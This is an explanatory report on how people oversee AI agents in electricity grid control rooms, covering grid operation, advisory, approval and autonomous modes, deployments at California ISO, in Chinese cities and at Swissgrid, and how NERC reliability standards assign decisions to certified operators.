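# Human oversight of AI agents in electricity grid control rooms

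## How a control room runs the grid

An electricity grid control room is where a company operates a high-voltage network, day and night. Certified staff called system operators watch measurements from substations and power stations, switch lines in and out, adjust voltages and order generators up or down. Grid companies have begun to give them AI agents, software that can summarise alarms, run studies and propose such actions. Researchers are building agents that carry out the actions themselves. Human oversight of these agents means that a person can follow what an agent is doing and can correct or stop it before it does harm. How far that is possible depends on the physics of the grid and the established working habits of the control room.

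### Balance, voltage and heat

Nobody can yet store electricity cheaply in very large quantities, so power stations have to produce most of it at the moment customers use it. Operators can tell whether supply matches demand from the frequency, which is the number of cycles the alternating current completes each second. The standard is 60 hertz in North America and 50 in Europe. The *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021), published by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's reliability standards, compares an interconnection, or all the grids that run in step with one another, to a single large machine whose speed is the frequency. The machine slows down when customers draw more power than the generators supply and speeds up when they draw less. These changes spread over long distances. In an example from the *Reliability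 Primer* (2024), by staff of the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the sudden loss of one large generator in Kentucky lowers the frequency from Miami to Toronto. If frequency falls very low, automatic devices disconnect blocks of customers to save the rest of the system.

Voltage, roughly the electrical pressure at a given point, has to be controlled more locally. Maintaining it requires reactive power, the part of the flow that does no useful work itself but sustains the electric and magnetic fields inside motors, transformers and lines. FERC compares reactive power to one of three people rolling a heavy ball across a slope. Two push the ball forward while the third keeps it from rolling downhill, and without the third it would never arrive. Reactive power does not travel far, so generators and other equipment near the customers have to supply it. Heavily loaded lines also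 consume a lot of it, so shortages tend to come when the grid is busiest. A severe enough shortage causes a "voltage collapse", in which voltage falls uncontrollably until automatic relays cut off customers or generators.

Every line also has a rating, the most power it can safely carry. Current heats the metal and makes it stretch, so an overloaded line sags. If it comes too close to a tree, it short-circuits. Companies commonly set one rating for normal use and a higher one for emergencies, which may apply for only two or four hours.

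Power divides among all the available paths, with more of it on the easier ones, so an operator cannot directly turn down the flow on a single line. Operators shift the flow mainly by changing what generators produce or which lines are in service. Because the paths are connected, one failure can lead to others. When an overloaded line trips (disconnects itself), its power moves at once to the remaining lines, and one of those may then overload and trip too. A cascade like this began in Ohio on 14 August 2003 and blacked out an area with about 50 million people, according to *August 14th Blackout*, the 2004 report of the official investigation by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force.

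### N-1 security

The industry protects the grid by assuming that something is always about to fail. A grid has N-1 security if losing any one element, such as a line, transformer or generator, would leave everything else within its limits.

*Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example on an invented grid. Three parallel lines join Seattle and Renton. One is out of service, and the other two are each running at about 70% of their thermal limit. If either line failed, the remaining one would have to carry 70 + 70 = 140% of its limit. It would trip, and a cascade might follow. The grid is therefore not N-1 secure, and the operator has to act now, even though every line is still within its limit.

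Much of a system operator's work is preparing for failures that have not happened and on most days will not. This makes the work hard to judge from outside. A proposal to switch a line can look harmless on the live display even if it would leave the grid one fault away from a cascade, and recognizing the danger takes a calculation or long experience. When an element does fail, the operators have at most 30 minutes to return the grid to a state in which it could survive the next loss. For some parts of the grid, companies also guard against two losses at once, for instance where two lines share a tower and one lightning strike could take out both.

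### One cycle of work

The cycle begins with SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the system that collects measurements from the field and sends commands back. NERC notes that most SCADA systems poll their measuring points every two to six seconds. Even a fairly small grid company takes in thousands of readings each time. The readings are taken at slightly different times, some are missing, and a few are wrong.

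The energy management system, the control-room software that analyses the readings, therefore starts by cleaning them up. Its state estimator combines them with a model of the network to calculate one consistent set of voltages and flows for the whole grid. Contingency analysis starts from this estimate, removes one element, recalculates the flows, then puts the element back and removes the next. For a territory as large as the western interconnection, a single run can cover more than 9,000 such cases. The software flags a case as potentially harmful when it would bring equipment to 95% of its rating, and as harmful above 100%. For the Seattle–Renton lines it calculated a loading of 134.8%, slightly below the operator's mental estimate, presumably because other routes would pick up some of the power.

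NERC's standards require an assessment of this kind at least every 30 minutes. Anderson and colleagues report that most companies make one every five minutes, so that they have time to repair the model before the deadline if a program fails to reach a solution.

The calculation has several weaknesses. It compares a steady state before the failure with a steady state after it, and assumes that the grid gets from one to the other without losing stability. It generally leaves equipment that would trip next in service, so it does not follow a cascade to its end. It can test only against limits that engineers have already entered. If the model shows a switch as closed when it is open, the results will be wrong, however precise they are. An AI agent that calls the same program has the same weaknesses.

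A person then judges the results. *Documenting Real-time Assessment Internal Controls* (2020), from ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that enforce the standards, describes the assessment as a human evaluation of the output of the state estimator and the contingency analysis. The standards set how often the assessment must happen but leave the method open. Under NERC's guidance document *Real-time Assessment* (2017), a company whose tools have failed may rely on a neighbour's results or on offline studies, provided these match present conditions.

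Operators in the United States mostly come from line crews, substations or naval reactors. Anderson and colleagues describe them as recognising a pattern from past events, thinking of one action that fits, and running it through in their heads. In unusual situations they also check the action in a simulator. They consider another action only if the first one fails, whereas engineers tend to compare many options and pick the best by calculation. A ranked table of twelve alternatives doesn't match how operators think, and the report warns that they will probably leave tools that produce one unused.

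The operator considers remedies in a fairly fixed order. The first are free: connecting or disconnecting equipment that supplies or absorbs reactive power, changing a generator's voltage setting, or switching a line. The next cost money, chiefly redispatch, which means telling some generators to produce more and others less. Cutting off customers is the last resort. The operator tests the chosen steps against the present state of the grid and then against the other contingencies, since fixing one overload can easily create another. The operator then submits the plan to a higher-level control room for review.

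Operators carry out an action by sending a command through SCADA or by telephoning a power station, another control room or a field crew, who may have to drive to the site and turn a crank. When an operator gives a spoken instruction, the receiver repeats it and the operator confirms that the repetition was right. SCADA then reports the new switch position and flows, and the next contingency analysis shows whether the problem has gone.

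### Who does what

In North America, NERC's standards divide this work among several kinds of organisation. A *transmission operator* runs the lines and substations in its own area; FERC counts about 174 of them in the United States. A *balancing authority*, of which there are about 101, keeps generation and demand matched within its boundary. A *reliability coordinator* monitors a whole region, and can direct the other two and refuse planned outages. One organisation may hold several of these roles, and the people at the desks are called system operators in all three.

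In the Seattle–Renton case, the transmission operator is the first to be responsible for fixing the overload. If switching does not fix it and generators have to change their output, the balancing authority gets involved. Only the reliability coordinator is in a position to notice that relieving Seattle's overload would overload someone else's line.

In Europe, by contrast, a single company, the transmission system operator, usually does both the transmission and the balancing work. The term always means a grid company, never a person on shift. RTE in France is one example, and Germany has four such companies. Regional coordination centres such as Coreso in Brussels study security across borders ahead of time and send the companies coordinated measures. A company may decline a measure that would breach its own security limits, and the centres do not command the grid in real time as an American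 reliability coordinator can.

### The automation already there

Most control actions still pass through people, but the fastest have always been automatic and happen before an operator could respond. Protective relays measure current and voltage, and open a circuit breaker to isolate the damaged section when they detect a fault. Often they close it again after a preset delay, in case the fault was only temporary, such as a branch brushing the wire. Voltage regulators adjust the reactive power of generators. Turbine governors respond to changes in frequency. With a typical setting, a deviation of 5%, or 3 hertz, would call up a generator's full output.

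Governors stop a fall in frequency without bringing it back to 60 hertz. That is the task of automatic generation control, a program in the energy management system that adjusts power stations over the following minutes. It works from a quantity called the area control error, recalculated at least every six seconds. Leaving out small corrections for meters and clocks, the formula is

ACE = (actual net outflow − scheduled net outflow) − 10*B* × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

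where *B*, a negative number in megawatts per 0.1 hertz, expresses the area's share of the common duty to support frequency. NERC works through the case of an area that has bought 300 megawatts and is receiving 310, with *B* = −50 and frequency at 60.01 hertz. The first bracket is −310 + 300 = −10. The second term is −10 × (−50) × 0.01 = +5. The error is −5 megawatts: the area should be generating 5 megawatts more, even though frequency is slightly high.

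People choose the program's formula and settings, test it, and can switch it off, but no one approves the individual adjustments. The same is true of remedial action schemes, which trip generators or take other set steps under conditions that engineers have approved in advance. *Grid Reliability During Normal Operations* (2025), a set of slides from the Energy Systems Integration Group, describes slower controls, which act over minutes, as often involving operator inputs and manual actions. The grid has therefore long run on a mixture of automatic and human control, and no existing grid has a human approve every action. The open questions are which decisions people should oversee, and whether they should do it beforehand, at the moment of action or afterwards.

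### What makes an AI agent different

An AI agent is software, built on a learned model, that chooses and runs a series of steps to reach a goal it was given. One such step might be calling a grid simulator. Control rooms already use several kinds of software that might be mistaken for an AI agent.

Automatic generation control follows a fixed rule, so anyone with the formula and the readings can work out what it will do next. A forecasting model learns from data, but its output is only a number, such as tomorrow evening's demand, and a person or another system has to decide how to act on it. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, covers both such forecasts and tools that give operators recommendations. An optimiser proposes actions, such as the cheapest pattern of generation that keeps every line within its limit. Its inner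 workings may be hard to follow, but people wrote the objective and the limits, and anyone can check whether the answer stays within the limits.

When an agent is told to relieve the Seattle–Renton overload, much less is settled in advance. The agent chooses which alarms and logs to read, which study to run first, whether to try switching before redispatch, and when to stop looking. It may call a forecast and an optimiser, and it may take different steps on a second attempt. Depending on its authority, it may only inform the operator, prepare an action for a person to release, or act without waiting. A reviewer who sees only the final proposal cannot tell whether the agent worked from the current state of the switches, or which contingencies it never tested.

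Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021) found in *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* that the critical tools are poorly connected, so staff read each output separately and draw the conclusions themselves, often while working on several tasks with different deadlines. An agent is appealing because it could combine the outputs for them, but operators come to understand the state of their grid by doing that work.

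*Digital Twin + AI* (Choi, Jain and Zhang, 2024), a presentation on the control room of the future, assigns forecasts and recommendations to AI and leaves the final decision to the operator. This makes the operator responsible for the decision but doesn't ensure that they could have decided otherwise. An operator has the final decision in name only if they release a switching plan for Seattle without knowing that the third line is out, without any way to test an alternative, or with only forty seconds left. Whether oversight can change an outcome depends on what the operator knows, is able to do and has time for.

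## What AI agents do in control rooms now

Most AI agents that grid companies use today read, calculate and write reports. A few draw up switching plans that an operator then carries out or releases. The clearest case of an AI system acting by itself is in Switzerland, where it calls up reserve power to balance supply and demand. No grid company appears to have publicly reported an AI agent that switches high-voltage lines in live operation without a person releasing each action.

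### Three modes

In *advice mode*, an agent only provides information. An operator who agrees with it still has to write the switching order and send the command. In *approval mode*, the agent prepares the action, but a person must release it before it happens. In *autonomous mode*, the agent acts without a person releasing each action, although people may set its limits, watch it and switch it off. If an agent's action goes ahead unless somebody objects within sixty seconds, that is also autonomous mode, because the action can happen while the operator is busy on the telephone and has not released it.

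NERC's November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations divides AI use similarly, into decision support, co-pilot and active control. It states that the operator should have the final input. Advice mode and approval mode meet that condition, but autonomous mode does so only if setting limits beforehand or overriding the agent afterwards counts as input.

One piece of software can work in different modes for different tasks. For example, an agent might text a repair crew unprompted but need a person's approval before it opens a circuit breaker.

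### One overload in three modes

The Seattle–Renton overload shows how the modes differ. Suppose each line can safely carry 500 megawatts and the two still in service are carrying 350 each. If one failed, the other would have to carry nearly all 700.

An agent reads the results of the contingency analysis, runs some power-flow studies and finds two measures. Reconnecting some lines at a substation would divert 120 megawatts to another route at no cost. Moving 150 megawatts of generation from one side of the bottleneck to the other would help further, and if 80% of that shift shows up on these lines, the total becomes

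700 − 120 − (0.8 × 150) = 460 megawatts.

One line could carry that at 92% of its limit, just below the software's 95% threshold for flagging the case. But suppose the agent has missed that the other route belongs to a neighbouring company and is already heavily loaded.

In advice mode, the operator sees the overload and the two measures on a screen. To carry them out, the operator has to test them in the study program, ring the balancing authority about the generators, and write the switching order. The operator could notice the neighbour's line at any of these steps.

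In approval mode, the agent delivers the plan with the breaker commands filled in and the request to the power stations drafted, and the operator reads it and releases or rejects it. This saves several minutes, but the operator would have used that time to look at the other route. Catching the mistake now depends on how critically the operator reads a finished proposal, and people tend to follow automated advice despite contrary evidence, which is known as automation bias.

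In autonomous mode, the agent sends the breaker commands, waits for SCADA to confirm them, reruns the contingency analysis and then requests the change in generation. The operator sees the switching only afterwards, in a log entry and the changed power flows. The operator can reverse it, but by then the neighbour's line has already been carrying the extra power. Protection against this mistake must therefore be in place beforehand, either as a limit on what the agent may switch or as a check that runs outside the agent.

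### Outage review in California

The California Independent System Operator (California ISO), as reliability coordinator for much of the western United States, checks that planned maintenance outages of lines and generators don't together leave the grid insecure. Its assistant for this work, Genie, comes from the software company OATI. The fullest account of Genie is OATI's own article about a 2026 industry panel, Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, which describes the system as live in production.

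More than 500 new requests for generator outages and 200 for transmission outages arrive each day, and reviewing them takes about 40 hours of analysts' time, an average of about three and a half minutes each. Genie processes more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night, or roughly one a second. It checks how each outage appears in the grid model and how it would affect the market, compares it with past outages, and searches the text for keywords. According to the trade outlet GovTech, the tool can also flag a planned outage that doesn't match earlier ones on the same equipment.

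When analysts start work, they find a report with the anomalies marked. They can ask questions about operating procedures and get answers with citations, and another agent watches critical outages and raises alerts as conditions change. A map shows how much spare generating capacity each balancing authority has, which the company could not see before. The analysts decide on every request, so this is advice mode, and most of the work is done hours or months before the outage begins. OATI presents the deployment as proof from a live control room, but an analyst with a morning to question a flag has a much easier job than an operator with half an hour to clear an overload.

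California ISO presented the results at the panel, but the public account of them comes from the vendor. California ISO's own statement in 2025 was more careful. Its technology chief, Khaled Abdul-Rahman, told Enlit, another trade outlet, that better situational awareness and freed-up time could make a real difference, and that operators would be able to test the product later that year. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reported that OATI had trained the models on past outages, internal dictionaries and operating procedures. In July 2025, staff were testing the four agents one at a time to catch any hallucinations (plausible but false output) before combining them.

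Khuhro gives speeds but no error rates, and does not name the underlying language model. For oversight, how often the nightly report misses a dangerous combination of outages matters more than how fast it runs. When the audience asked about missed events, the panel recommended comparing the AI's output with classical methods and keeping people in the loop as a second line of defence. How well analysts catch what the report misses depends on how carefully they still review requests it has not flagged.

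### Agents that run the simulator

An agent that proposes a remedy has to calculate its effect, but language models are unreliable at long numerical calculations. Several laboratories therefore use the language model to interpret the request and choose which study to run, and use an established power-flow program to do the arithmetic.

*GridMind*, a US research system from Argonne National Laboratory, answers questions asked in ordinary English. One agent schedules generation. Another takes in a weather forecast, simulates a hurricane, and works out which equipment could fail and how the outages might spread. The user gets a recommendation with an explanation, and the numbers come from tested solvers. Researchers tried the system on standard test grids with several language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, both from 2025. The laboratory reports consistently correct results with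 all of them, which is encouraging, but the test grids had none of the missing readings and wrongly recorded switches found in a real grid. Argonne calls GridMind a "co-pilot", but it works in advice mode because it only makes recommendations.

*Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes eGridGPT, a broader design from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory. A coordinating program takes the operator's question and divides the work among specialised agents. The agents can run tests on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid, which draws on operational models of the western interconnection and of the Southwest Power Pool in the central United States. The answer then determines what the operator's display shows. One intended use is to match incoming SCADA alarms with actions the operator could take. The report dates from November 2024, before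 the models Argonne used. It treats testing, validation and human oversight as conditions for using such a system in a control room.

At the 2026 panel, Alex Anderson of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, another US government laboratory, said that language models have broad knowledge of power systems but invent categories of data and sometimes write database queries in the wrong language. To address this, the laboratory bases its agents on the Common Information Model, an open standard vocabulary for describing grid equipment, its connections and its measurements. Like a human operator, the agents look for overloads and voltage problems, identify the paths the power is taking, check reactive limits and generator settings, and rerun the contingency analysis with the recommended action included. They still need current data. According to Khuhro, Anderson warned that stale data lead to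 invalid answers and potentially to cascading failures.

The French grid company RTE has published the most detail on how an agent works with a simulator. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes an interface to pypowsybl, simulation software that RTE uses in-house. The interface uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI models to tools and data. The agent has 34 tools, which load a grid model, change an element, calculate flows, run an N-1 analysis or draw a diagram. In one example, the user asks what would happen if line 171 failed in a standard 118-node test grid. A planning agent proposes a list of steps, which the user approves or corrects. A second agent then runs the steps and reports back. The agent is designed to ask for approval again whenever the study enters a new round.

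Tool calls under this protocol normally have no memory of one another, so an agent could take a line out in one call and find it back in service in the next. RTE's interface therefore keeps the modified grid in memory for the whole session. The results can also be too long for a language model to read, so the interface removes entries that are not binding and aggregates others before the agent sees them. The full results remain available on request, but someone who reads only the agent's conclusion sees a summary of filtered results. To help engineers check that conclusion, the interface can export the study as a program that they can rerun without the agent.

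RTE's agent runs studies and cannot send commands to the grid. In preliminary tests, it completed a multi-step N-1 analysis on standard test grids and on grid models as large as RTE's own. Picault and Goubet do not name the language model, and they leave quantitative benchmarks for later. They also want to restrict tools by user role, so that control-room staff could not use those that alter the structure of the grid model.

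### Switching plans for congestion

Grid companies can often avoid the cost of redispatch by switching. A substation can usually connect its lines in more than one arrangement, and changing the arrangement sends power along different paths. But the number of combinations quickly becomes too large for anyone to check by hand.

TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and part of Germany, uses a tool called GridOptions to search for switching strategies that reduce overloads. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025), which has a TenneT co-author, describes it as the first AI-based decision-support tool deployed in a transmission control room. GridOptions takes in a forecast of the grid for up to the next 24 hours and produces a set of strategies that score well and differ from one another.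 The operator might see one that removes more of the overload in six steps and another that removes less in two. Operators choose among the strategies and carry out the switching. Software of this kind is closer to an optimiser than to an agent that picks its own steps, but it has got further into daily use than most agents have.

The tool shows evidence for and against each option instead of a single recommendation to accept or reject. Leyli-abadi and colleagues expect this to draw on operators' expertise and reduce both blind acceptance and blind rejection. Anderson and colleagues, by contrast, expected American operators to ignore long lists of alternatives. Both may be right, since a planner working on tomorrow's congestion has time to compare strategies, while an operator facing an overload now does not.

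*GridOptions Tool*, a paper on the method, reports that the tool's strategies were significantly better than both no switching and the strategies operators already knew. This result doesn't show whether operators make better decisions with the tool, which is harder to measure. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a 2025 thesis from Delft, places GridOptions and similar deployed tools in "assistance mode", meaning they supply context and recommendations.

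Researchers have also built agents that do the switching themselves, so far on simulated grids. They use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The agent receives the line loadings and switch positions, chooses an action such as reconnecting a line at a substation, and gets a reward based on the simulated result. Over many simulated days, it learns which actions keep the grid running. Viebahn (2022), of TenneT, discusses a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network, in which such agents operate an artificial grid in autonomous mode, without human help, and lose only points for bad decisions.

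An agent trained this way can meet a situation unlike any in its training and act anyway. Antoine Marot of RTE and colleagues propose that the agent raise an alarm in advance when it has low confidence in its actions, so that a person can take over in time. This works only if the agent's confidence predicts its mistakes well. Other researchers have returned reinforcement-learning agents to an advisory role, in which they suggest remedies for the next day's plan or for a current overload.

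Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) looked at programs that optimise switching and found them not yet fit for the control room. A simplified calculation, DC power flow, is good enough for finding overheated lines, but it leaves out voltage and reactive power, so a plan that fixes an overload could still cause a voltage problem. The full AC calculation includes both, but programs that use it are still too slow for same-day or day-ahead planning. NESO also found that the programs had minimal user interfaces and integrated poorly with the grid models that other control-room tools use.

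### City grids in China

Chinese grid companies have put language-model agents closer to live switching than the companies in any of the American or French examples have. Most of the evidence comes from newspapers quoting the companies' staff, and most of it concerns city networks.

The State Grid subsidiary that supplies Hangzhou uses an agent called Guangqing, which it developed itself. *电网调度效率提升三倍，供电能力提升近两成 迎峰度夏，杭州来了位AI调度员* (张, 张 and 张, 2026) reports from the control room during a heatwave in August. Demand in one district was climbing and a 220-kilovolt substation risked becoming overloaded. The head of the shift typed in the problem, and the agent produced a load map, an analysis and a plan for moving some of the demand to other substations. The shift staff then issued the instructions. The shift head estimated that this happened at least half an hour sooner than if staff had worked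 out the plan themselves. Its one unprompted action is to text local staff a likely cause after a brief voltage dip, and they sometimes ring the affected factory before the factory reports anything. The company credits the agent with tripling the speed of dispatching and raising supply capability by 18.2%, but doesn't explain how it measured either.

The agent in Xiong'an, a new city south of Beijing, works in approval mode. 李 (2026), in *雄安有个“电力智能管家*, describes a system built by the local grid company and the control-system maker NARI, on trial since February 2026. It forecasts the state of the grid 48 hours ahead. When several lines fail together, it produces plans for moving load and scores them on how many switches they need, how heavily they load the equipment, what risk they leave and whether the protective relays would still suit the new arrangement. A dispatcher said it takes less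 than a minute to deliver plans for extreme faults that might otherwise take hours to resolve. Every instruction must be checked against safety rules, confirmed by a person and logged. By the company's count, it had handled more than 20 abnormal events with the agent by late July. That is too few to show how the arrangement works in a rare emergency, when a dispatcher would be most tempted to accept a one-minute plan without reading it.

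Shenzhen has handed over the most work to AI, according to 科技日报's *国内首个超大城市电网调度大模型“天璇-灵曦”在深圳运行满周年* (2026). Its dispatch model, Tianxuan-Lingxi, had been running for a year by September 2026. It filters alarms and reviews operation tickets, the written sequences of switching steps that crews and dispatchers follow. A dispatcher used to spend about 30 minutes reviewing each ticket, and the model takes ten-odd seconds. The model now does the checking, which people usually keep for themselves. If dispatchers no longer read the tickets closely, an error in the model's review could carry through to the switching.

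Since the start of 2026 the Shenzhen model has also helped with "self-healing" on the 10-kilovolt network, which restores power after a fault by switching customers to another supply. Successful restorations take 1.5 minutes on average. The newspaper does not say how much of the switching the model decides, or whether a person approves it. Conventional automation has long been able to restore local networks by fixed rules, so the speed alone does not show that a language model is in control. Even if the model were in control, a mistake on these distribution lines would normally cut power to a neighbourhood, not start a cascade of failures across a region.

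On 1 December 2026, China's National Energy Administration listed 93 pilot projects for AI in energy. 徐 and 张 (2026), in *国网浙江电力6个项目入选国家能源局“人工智能+”能源试点项目清单*, describe one in Zhejiang province, still under development, as a "smart driving" hub for the grid of a very large city, covering perception, decision and control. 朱 (2026), in *新研究提出大模型智能体电网调度框架*, reports on a more gradual plan from researchers at South China University of Technology. Agents would begin with single tasks such as forecasting and fault analysis, then work across several desks, and finally coordinate dispatch from end to end under human supervision. They could choose only from a set of actions known to be safe, and their authority would grow as they proved reliable on low-risk work.

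### Automatic balancing in Switzerland

Swissgrid, the Swiss transmission company, has an AI system that buys control energy on its own. The company needs this energy when generation and demand drift from the schedule, and gets it by paying power stations and other suppliers to produce more or less at short notice. According to Swissgrid's *Optimizer Autopilot*, the company tries to use manual reserve first and save the faster automatic reserve for critical situations. Operators used to judge how large the imbalance would become and which reserve to call on. Now the Autopilot forecasts the need, selects the cheapest suitable offers and activates them without anyone releasing each order.

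Swissgrid's system for activating control energy at first only advised operators, who hardly used it. They had been doing this work for decades and doubted that a machine could do it better. They also didn't have time to review the system's advice for a decision that recurs all day. The company brought interns into the control centre to increase use of the tool (Swissgrid, 2026). It then moved to full automation between January and May 2025, so operators no longer review each decision before the energy is ordered. They still check the results regularly afterwards.

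In its annual report for 2025, Swissgrid credits the Autopilot with saving tens of millions of francs. The company has published much less about the Autopilot's errors, or about how an operator would recognise a bad forecast before the energy is ordered.

Balancing suits this kind of automation better than switching does. Ordering 50 megawatts too much reserve wastes money, but the next order can correct the error. An imbalance also shows up quickly in the grid's frequency, whereas a wrong switching action can stay hidden until the next line fails. The Autopilot also has a narrow job. As Swissgrid describes it, it uses a forecast to choose among offers and cannot decide which study to run next, as a language-model agent can. Grids already had automatic control for faster tasks, and the Autopilot extends it to a slower one that people used to do by hand.

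### What grid companies plan

American grid companies say they intend to use AI to advise operators. ERCOT describes recommendations that help its operators decide faster. Khan (2026), in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, rules out going beyond advice for now. Khan is chief strategy officer of PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, and wrote in October that the company was "not talking about autonomous operation of the grid". Khan lists uses including outage planning, forecasting, transformer health and operator training. PJM's working example is a tool that reviews applications to connect new power stations, a task done outside the control room.

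Vendors are more ambitious. Eurelectric's *Enline* (2026), a product description on the European electricity industry's website, offers distribution companies an agent layer that runs the control room's existing analysis tools and briefs the operators. The description contains little information about how well the product works.

Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, found American utilities using AI mainly to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first. Uneven results and results that nobody could audit held back wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not work out afterwards what an AI system had read and done, and why. In China, people in the industry told 经济参考报 (*迎峰度夏迎来“AI调度员” “AI+能源”加速落地应用*, 2026) that they expect people to keep making the decisions, with AI assisting them, for a long time. The climate scientist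 Chen Deliang told the newspaper that he wanted any such system to explain its result, the risks and the deciding factors.

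## Who may decide under existing reliability standards

American grid companies keep AI in an advisory role partly out of caution and partly because of reliability rules. No North American reliability standard appears to forbid an AI agent from opening a transmission line, but the standards require a certified person at every real-time desk and treat commands to the grid as something people give. An agent's remaining authority depends on the wording of a few definitions, most of which NERC settled before language models were widely used.

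### How a standard binds a grid company

In the United States, reliability standards are enforceable under section 215 of the Federal Power Act, which allows FERC to certify one organisation to write them. FERC certified NERC in 2006. NERC drafts each standard with the industry and submits it to FERC. Companies must comply once FERC has approved the standard and its start date has passed. Either NERC or FERC can enforce it, as FERC (2026) explains in Order No. 919, which approved cybersecurity standards in March.

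NERC's *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, sent to the US Department of Energy in April 2024, reports over 1,800 registered companies and over 100 standards. Six regional bodies, including ReliabilityFirst, do much of the compliance checking. Penalties in the United States can exceed a million dollars a day for each violation.

The registered company is responsible for a breach of the standards. If an agent opens the wrong line and pushes the grid past its limits, regulators will pursue the company, even if a vendor built the agent and an operator was supposed to be watching it. The company may be able to recover money from the vendor under their contract, but it can't transfer its duty to comply.

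Only the requirements in a reliability standard, read with the glossary terms they use, are binding. The statement in NERC's 2024 white paper on AI that the operator should have the final input is advice, and a company that ignores it breaks no rule unless it also breaches a standard.

### A certified person at every desk

NERC's glossary defines a System Operator as "an individual" at a control center who operates the high-voltage grid in real time or directs its operation. On any ordinary reading, that excludes software. FERC approved changes to 18 glossary terms in its March order, but System Operator was not among them.

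NERC's *PER-003-2* requires reliability coordinators, transmission operators and balancing authorities to fill their real-time positions with System Operators who hold a NERC certificate. Operators earn the certificate by passing an exam and keep it through continuing education. As evidence of compliance, NERC expects a list of the positions, the operators' certificates or certificate numbers, and work schedules or logs showing who was on duty. Those records would not show whether the person at the desk devised every switching plan or released an agent's plans without reading them.

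A footnote about uncertified staff comes closest to describing an agent's position. Under wording that goes back to NERC's *PER-003-1 — Operating Personnel Credentials* (2011), these staff may perform reliability-related tasks only under the direct supervision of a certified operator at the same position, who keeps "ultimate responsibility" for the work. Trainees learn the job this way. The footnote covers "personnel", so it neither permits nor prohibits agents, but a company could copy the arrangement and have a certified operator supervise the agent. That would be harder than supervising a trainee, who works at human speed and stops when told to, whereas an agent could send five breaker commands while its supervisor was reading the first.

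Training rules are also written for human operators. NERC's *Operations Personnel Training* standard (PER-005-2) requires each company to list the real-time tasks that matter for reliability on its own grid and to build a training programme around them. The company must verify that each operator can perform their assigned tasks, and verify it again within six months if a task changes. In a petition to FERC about these duties, NERC pointed to system operators' primary responsibility for running the grid in real time. If an agent begins drafting switching plans, the operator's task arguably changes from devising a plan to checking one for faults. A careful company would add that task to its list and test operators on it, but no requirement mentions reviewing machine advice.

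The standard also covers support staff, whom the glossary defines as "individuals" who do work such as coordinating same-day or next-day outages. Genie now does part of this work overnight for California ISO. The standard requires training for the analysts who read Genie's report, but not for Genie itself.

Dahlgren explains in *PER-006 and You* that a matching rule has applied to power stations since April 2021. Plant staff who control a generator in real time and can receive instructions from grid operators need training on the protection systems that affect their unit.

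NERC has seen AI as a way to relieve staff shortages, suggesting in its 2024 comments that AI tools would let less experienced operators perform the tasks of more senior ones. That may be true of the calculations, but these operators still need the certificate and still supervise the tool.

### The duty to act and to keep looking

The standard that governs transmission operators' real-time work, TOP-001, puts its main duty on the company. Each transmission operator must act to keep its area reliable, either "via its own actions" or by issuing Operating Instructions. It must also ensure that the half-hourly assessment takes place, and start its operating plan when it finds that a limit has been exceeded. IRO-008 sets the same interval for reliability coordinators. (A separate standard, TOP-010, deals with the quality of the data and analysis behind the assessment.)

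The glossary lists what the assessment must take into account, such as demand, generation, outages, equipment ratings and the condition of protection systems. It allows a company to buy the assessment from a third party and does not require a person to run the programs or read the results. Under a literal reading, an agent could do the whole assessment. However, ReliabilityFirst, which audits companies on this duty, describes the assessment as a human evaluation of the software's output. Until a regulator rules on the point, a company would take a considerable risk by letting an agent assess the grid without anyone looking at the result.

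Acting differs from assessing because it often involves someone else's equipment. The glossary defines an Operating Instruction as "a command by operating personnel" to change or preserve the state or output of some part of the grid. The definition expressly excludes discussion of options for solving a problem. Generator operators must obey an Operating Instruction from their transmission operator unless they physically cannot or doing so would breach safety, equipment or legal requirements.

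### Opening one line in three modes

Suppose an agent plans to relieve the Seattle–Renton overload by opening another line, which carries power south from Renton. That power would then shift to other lines. To make room on them, another company's power station near the far end of the opened line must first lower its output by 40 megawatts. The plan therefore requires a telephone call to the station and a breaker command through SCADA.

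The existing rules fit advice mode well. The agent has only proposed an option, so there is no Operating Instruction until the system operator telephones the station. COM-002, the standard on operating communications, then requires the station's staff to repeat the instruction back, as usual. The operator sends the breaker command. A certified person has made the decision and given both commands, in line with the standards, but they do not require that person to know which contingencies the agent tested or how old its data were.

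Approval mode looks almost the same on paper. The agent drafts both steps and the operator releases them, and the release presumably counts as the command. The standards set no minimum time for reading a plan and require no test of whether the operator understood it, so an operator could release every plan within two seconds and still have a perfect compliance record.

The read-back would no longer be compulsory, though, if the agent itself telephoned the station after the release, using a synthetic voice. COM-002 would not prohibit the call, but it requires a read-back only for spoken instructions that are "person-to-person". A company that wanted to keep this check, which catches errors such as a misheard line number, would have to write it into its own procedures or have the operator make the call.

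In autonomous mode, nobody in the control room gives a command. If the agent operates a breaker, the company could reasonably argue that TOP-001 allows the company's own actions, and that software it has configured and authorised acts on its behalf. Automatic generation control and remedial action schemes already work this way. However, engineers must first review each remedial action scheme under PRC-012, and no equivalent review exists for an agent that chooses its actions while running.

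The defence is much weaker for the power station. The transmission operator needs another company to act, and the duty to obey applies to commands from operating personnel. Stations that follow automatic generation control have agreed in advance to respond to its signals. A station without such an agreement could reasonably ask to speak to a person. On this reading, an agent may have more freedom to open its own company's line than to ask a neighbour for 40 megawatts, even though opening the line could do more damage.

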